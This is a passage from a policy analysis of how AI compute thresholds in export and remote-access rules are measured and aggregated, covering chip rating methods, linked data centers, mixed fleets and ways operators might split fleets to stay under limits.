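Rounding can determine whether a group of chips near the threshold exceeds it. At the H100's TPP of 15,832, 758 chips exceed the threshold by 656 points. The draft treaty's figure of 15,824, based on a 16-bit rate rounded down to 989 trillion, puts the same 758 chips just below it.

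### Whose computing power counts

The threshold applies only to the computing power that a data center provides to the listed companies. A site with 100,000 H100s can therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest, which would at least make the total easier to document.

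How the rule treats several customers is less clear. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" with headquarters in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". Suppose a data center rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each has access to 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. The data center needs a license only if the two companies' totals are added together.

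Shared chips raise another problem, because one H100 in a cloud service may process requests from a Chinese customer and a Brazilian one within the same second. A regulator could count the whole chip or only the share of its time that the Chinese customer uses. If 10,000 H100s spend 5% of their time on Chinese customers, the first method gives 158 million TPP and the second gives 7.9 million.

Nor does TPP take account of how long the access lasts. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year and runs them at 40% of their 16-bit peak performs

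757 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds = about 9.4 × 10^24 operations

That total is just short of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes a model to have high-impact capabilities, yet the company would never have exceeded the capacity threshold. Another company that rented 7,570 H100s for five weeks would perform about the same number of operations but would be far above the capacity threshold. Ignoring duration is reasonable for an inference cap, where speed is the concern, but it is a weakness for controlling training.

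The total can also change after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers a later change of use, even by an owner who took no part in the original export. An operator who signs a new Chinese customer may therefore need a license for chips that have been running for years.

### When data centers are linked

According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if a network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The connection can be purely digital. Unlike the 2023 order, this test has no minimum link speed, so an operator can't avoid it just by installing a slower network.

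The test is harder to check, though, because an inspector can look up the speed of a cable but has to study the operator's software to learn whether two sites balance workloads. The three functions are also joined by "and". If two sites must perform all three to count as linked, an operator could avoid that by balancing requests between them but keeping their data separate.

Such a separation is easy for inference, because each site can hold its own copy of the model and a small program can send each new request to whichever site is less busy. The data center operators might not even know, because a customer who rents from both sites can run that program. Training would require the sites to exchange large amounts of data for weeks. That exchange would make it much harder to hide the link from the operators or to deny that it exists.

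Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the aggregation method to be key subjects of public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

### One site under five rules

A hypothetical site has 400 H100s, one rack of 72 GB300s and 200 of Groq's first chips, which keep model weights in on-die memory. The GB300 is the version of NVIDIA's B300 with faster 4-bit arithmetic. The table's last column divides the site's total by one H100's rating under the same counting rule.

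| Rule | 400 H100s | 72 GB300s | 200 Groq chips | Whole site | Site in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit rate (trillions per second) | 395,800 | 180,000 | 37,600 | 613,400 | 620 |
| Highest advertised rate (trillions per second) | 1,583,200 | 1,440,000 | 150,000 | 3,173,200 | 802 |
| TPP | 6,332,800 | 4,320,000 | 1,200,000 | 11,852,800 | 749 |
| H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's method) | 400 | 182 | 76 | 658 | 658 |
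| APP (weighted teraFLOPS) | 8,040 | 30 | 0 | 8,070 | 402 |

The 16-bit rule gives a low figure because it leaves out the extra speed the newer chips reach in shorter formats. A GB300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, and Groq's chip is four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

Adding up the chips' highest advertised rates gives the site a total five times as high as their 16-bit rates do, but the advertised rates are not comparable with one another. The H100 figure is for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, the GB300 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, and the Groq figure is for dense 8-bit integer arithmetic. Sparsity doubles the H100's rate, adds a third to the GB300's and adds nothing to Groq's. Using each chip's fastest dense rate instead lowers the total from 3.17 × 10^18 to 2.02 × 10^18 operations per second.

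TPP and Epoch AI's H100-equivalents give the same result for the H100s and the Groq chips but not for the GB300s. Each GB300 counts as 3.8 H100s by TPP but 2.5 by Epoch AI's method, because the latter uses the 8-bit rate. This difference could determine whether the site needs a license. At 11.85 million TPP, the site is just below the remote-access threshold, and ten more H100s would put it over. If the law instead set the threshold at 758 of Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, the operator could add 100 H100s.

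APP gives the strangest result because it is based on 64-bit operations. The H100's Tensor Cores perform 67 trillion of these per second, twice the rate of its general-purpose units, so each chip scores 20.1 as a non-vector processor. NVIDIA cut the 64-bit rate to about 1.4 trillion on the GB300, so the whole rack scores only as much as one and a half H100s. The Groq chips score zero. If the site's network counts as an ordinary one under APP, the site's total of 8,070 has no legal meaning, and its highest-rated computer is a single H100 server with a score of 161.

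With a model that has 100 billion active parameters, the site could process at most about 10.1 million tokens per second at its chips' fastest dense rates. The same calculation gives 3.1 million using the 16-bit total and 15.9 million using the advertised total. The sum of the fastest dense rates is the best of these figures for a cap on the speed of an AI system, although it isn't one of the five established rules.

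### Mixed fleets

TPP uses each chip's best format, even if the best formats differ across a site. If every chip in the example ran 8-bit arithmetic, the total would be 10.4 million, 12% below the official sum. The official sum is valid because the GB300s can run a 4-bit copy of the model while the H100s run an 8-bit one, but it would overstate the capacity of a site that ran a single format throughout.

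Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to keep records for such fleets to verify that an AI company has moved computing power away from making its models more capable. The company would log each job's chip type and chip-hours, convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios. A third party would audit the result.

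The ratios matter even when a company reports only percentages. Suppose it uses 20,000 H100s for research and 10,000 GB300s to serve customers. Research takes up 44% of its computing power under Epoch AI's ratio but 35% under the TPP ratio. The company could report a fall of nine percentage points by switching ratios, without moving any chips to other work. Dean and Larsen believe that thorough auditing could limit errors to about 6%, so a free choice of ratios could outweigh all the other errors together. Publishing the ratios would let outsiders redo the calculation, and a law could set them.

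Chip-hours also differ from operations, since an H100 that waits for memory most of the time uses as many chip-hours as one that runs near its peak. Dean and Larsen list idle chips separately, including spares and new racks not yet in use, and put them at 7% in one example. A cap on hardware should probably count spares that an operator can switch on within minutes, because otherwise an operator could call a tenth of its chips spares and use them whenever demand was high.

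### Prefill and decode on different chips

Operators can process prompts on chips with fast arithmetic and generate answers on chips with fast memory. A cap on operations performed can handle this by adding up the operations from both phases. With a model of 100 billion active parameters, a 4,000-token prompt takes 8 × 10^14 operations and a 500-token answer takes 10^14, regardless of which chips are used.

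But the rate needs an averaging period. By Aguirre's definition, if the prompt takes a tenth of a second to process, the first token has a rate of 8 × 10^15 operations per second, while later tokens, generated at 50 per second, have a rate of 10^13. Averaging over a minute or an hour, across all requests, would avoid such jumps.

Under a hardware cap, a suitable mix of chips raises output considerably. One example uses Llama 3 8B at 16 bits with the same prompt and answer, the roofline rates for the H100 and the H20, and a cap of 1.6 billion TPP.

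| Fleet | Chips | Requests per second | Share of 10^20 operations per second in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s for both phases | 101,000 H100s | 612,000 | 44% |
| H100s for prefill, H20s for decode | 85,000 H100s and 106,000 H20s | 1,317,000 | 95% |

Both fleets have the same TPP, but the mixed one serves more than twice as many requests. A fleet of only H20s would serve as many requests as the mixed fleet, because prefill uses the same amount of TPP on either chip. However, each user would wait almost seven times as long for the chips to process the prompt. The mixed fleet is still within 10^20 operations per second.

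The two phases do not have to run in the same building either. After prefill, the first chip has to send the key-value cache to the second. For a 4,000-token prompt, that is about 4.2 gigabits with this model. A link at 99 gigabits per second, just below the 2023 order's limit of 100, could carry about 24 caches per second, which is as many as one and a half H100s produce. A large operator would need thousands of these links, but none would have to exceed the limit. If the limit applied to each link separately, the prefill and decode chips would not count as one cluster, even though neither group could answer a request alone.

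### Splitting a fleet to stay under a limit

Any per-site limit gives operators a reason to build more sites. Under the remote-access rule, a Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unlinked data centers and have 7,570 in total, with a combined TPP of about 120 million. It could run one model on all of them by sending different requests to different sites. If ten different operators owned the data centers, each would know only about its own 757 chips.

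A limit per customer would prevent this, but someone would have to collect reports from every operator and match them. The register would need to identify individual chips, because a cloud company may rent them from one firm and lease them to another, and all three might report the same hardware. It would also need to trace ownership, as the remote-access rule already does in part by counting a subsidiary if its ultimate parent is in a listed country.

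The total that counts toward Aguirre's cap depends on how "AI system" is defined. If each running copy of a model is a separate system, no current system comes near 10^20 operations per second, and an operator could run a million copies without exceeding the cap. If the system is everything an operator runs, a cloud company with fifty small, unrelated models might exceed the cap even though none of them is fast. A better unit is all the copies of one model under common ownership, regardless of which buildings they run in or whether the chips are owned or rented.

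The operator could then retrain each copy slightly and call the results different models. A rule should therefore count together all versions derived from the same trained weights. This still leaves a gap for models whose weights are public. Ten independent companies could each run the same open model at the full 10^20, and if they let the copies work together, the combined system would run at ten times the cap. Counting the copies as one system would require evidence that they work together, which chip ratings don't provide.
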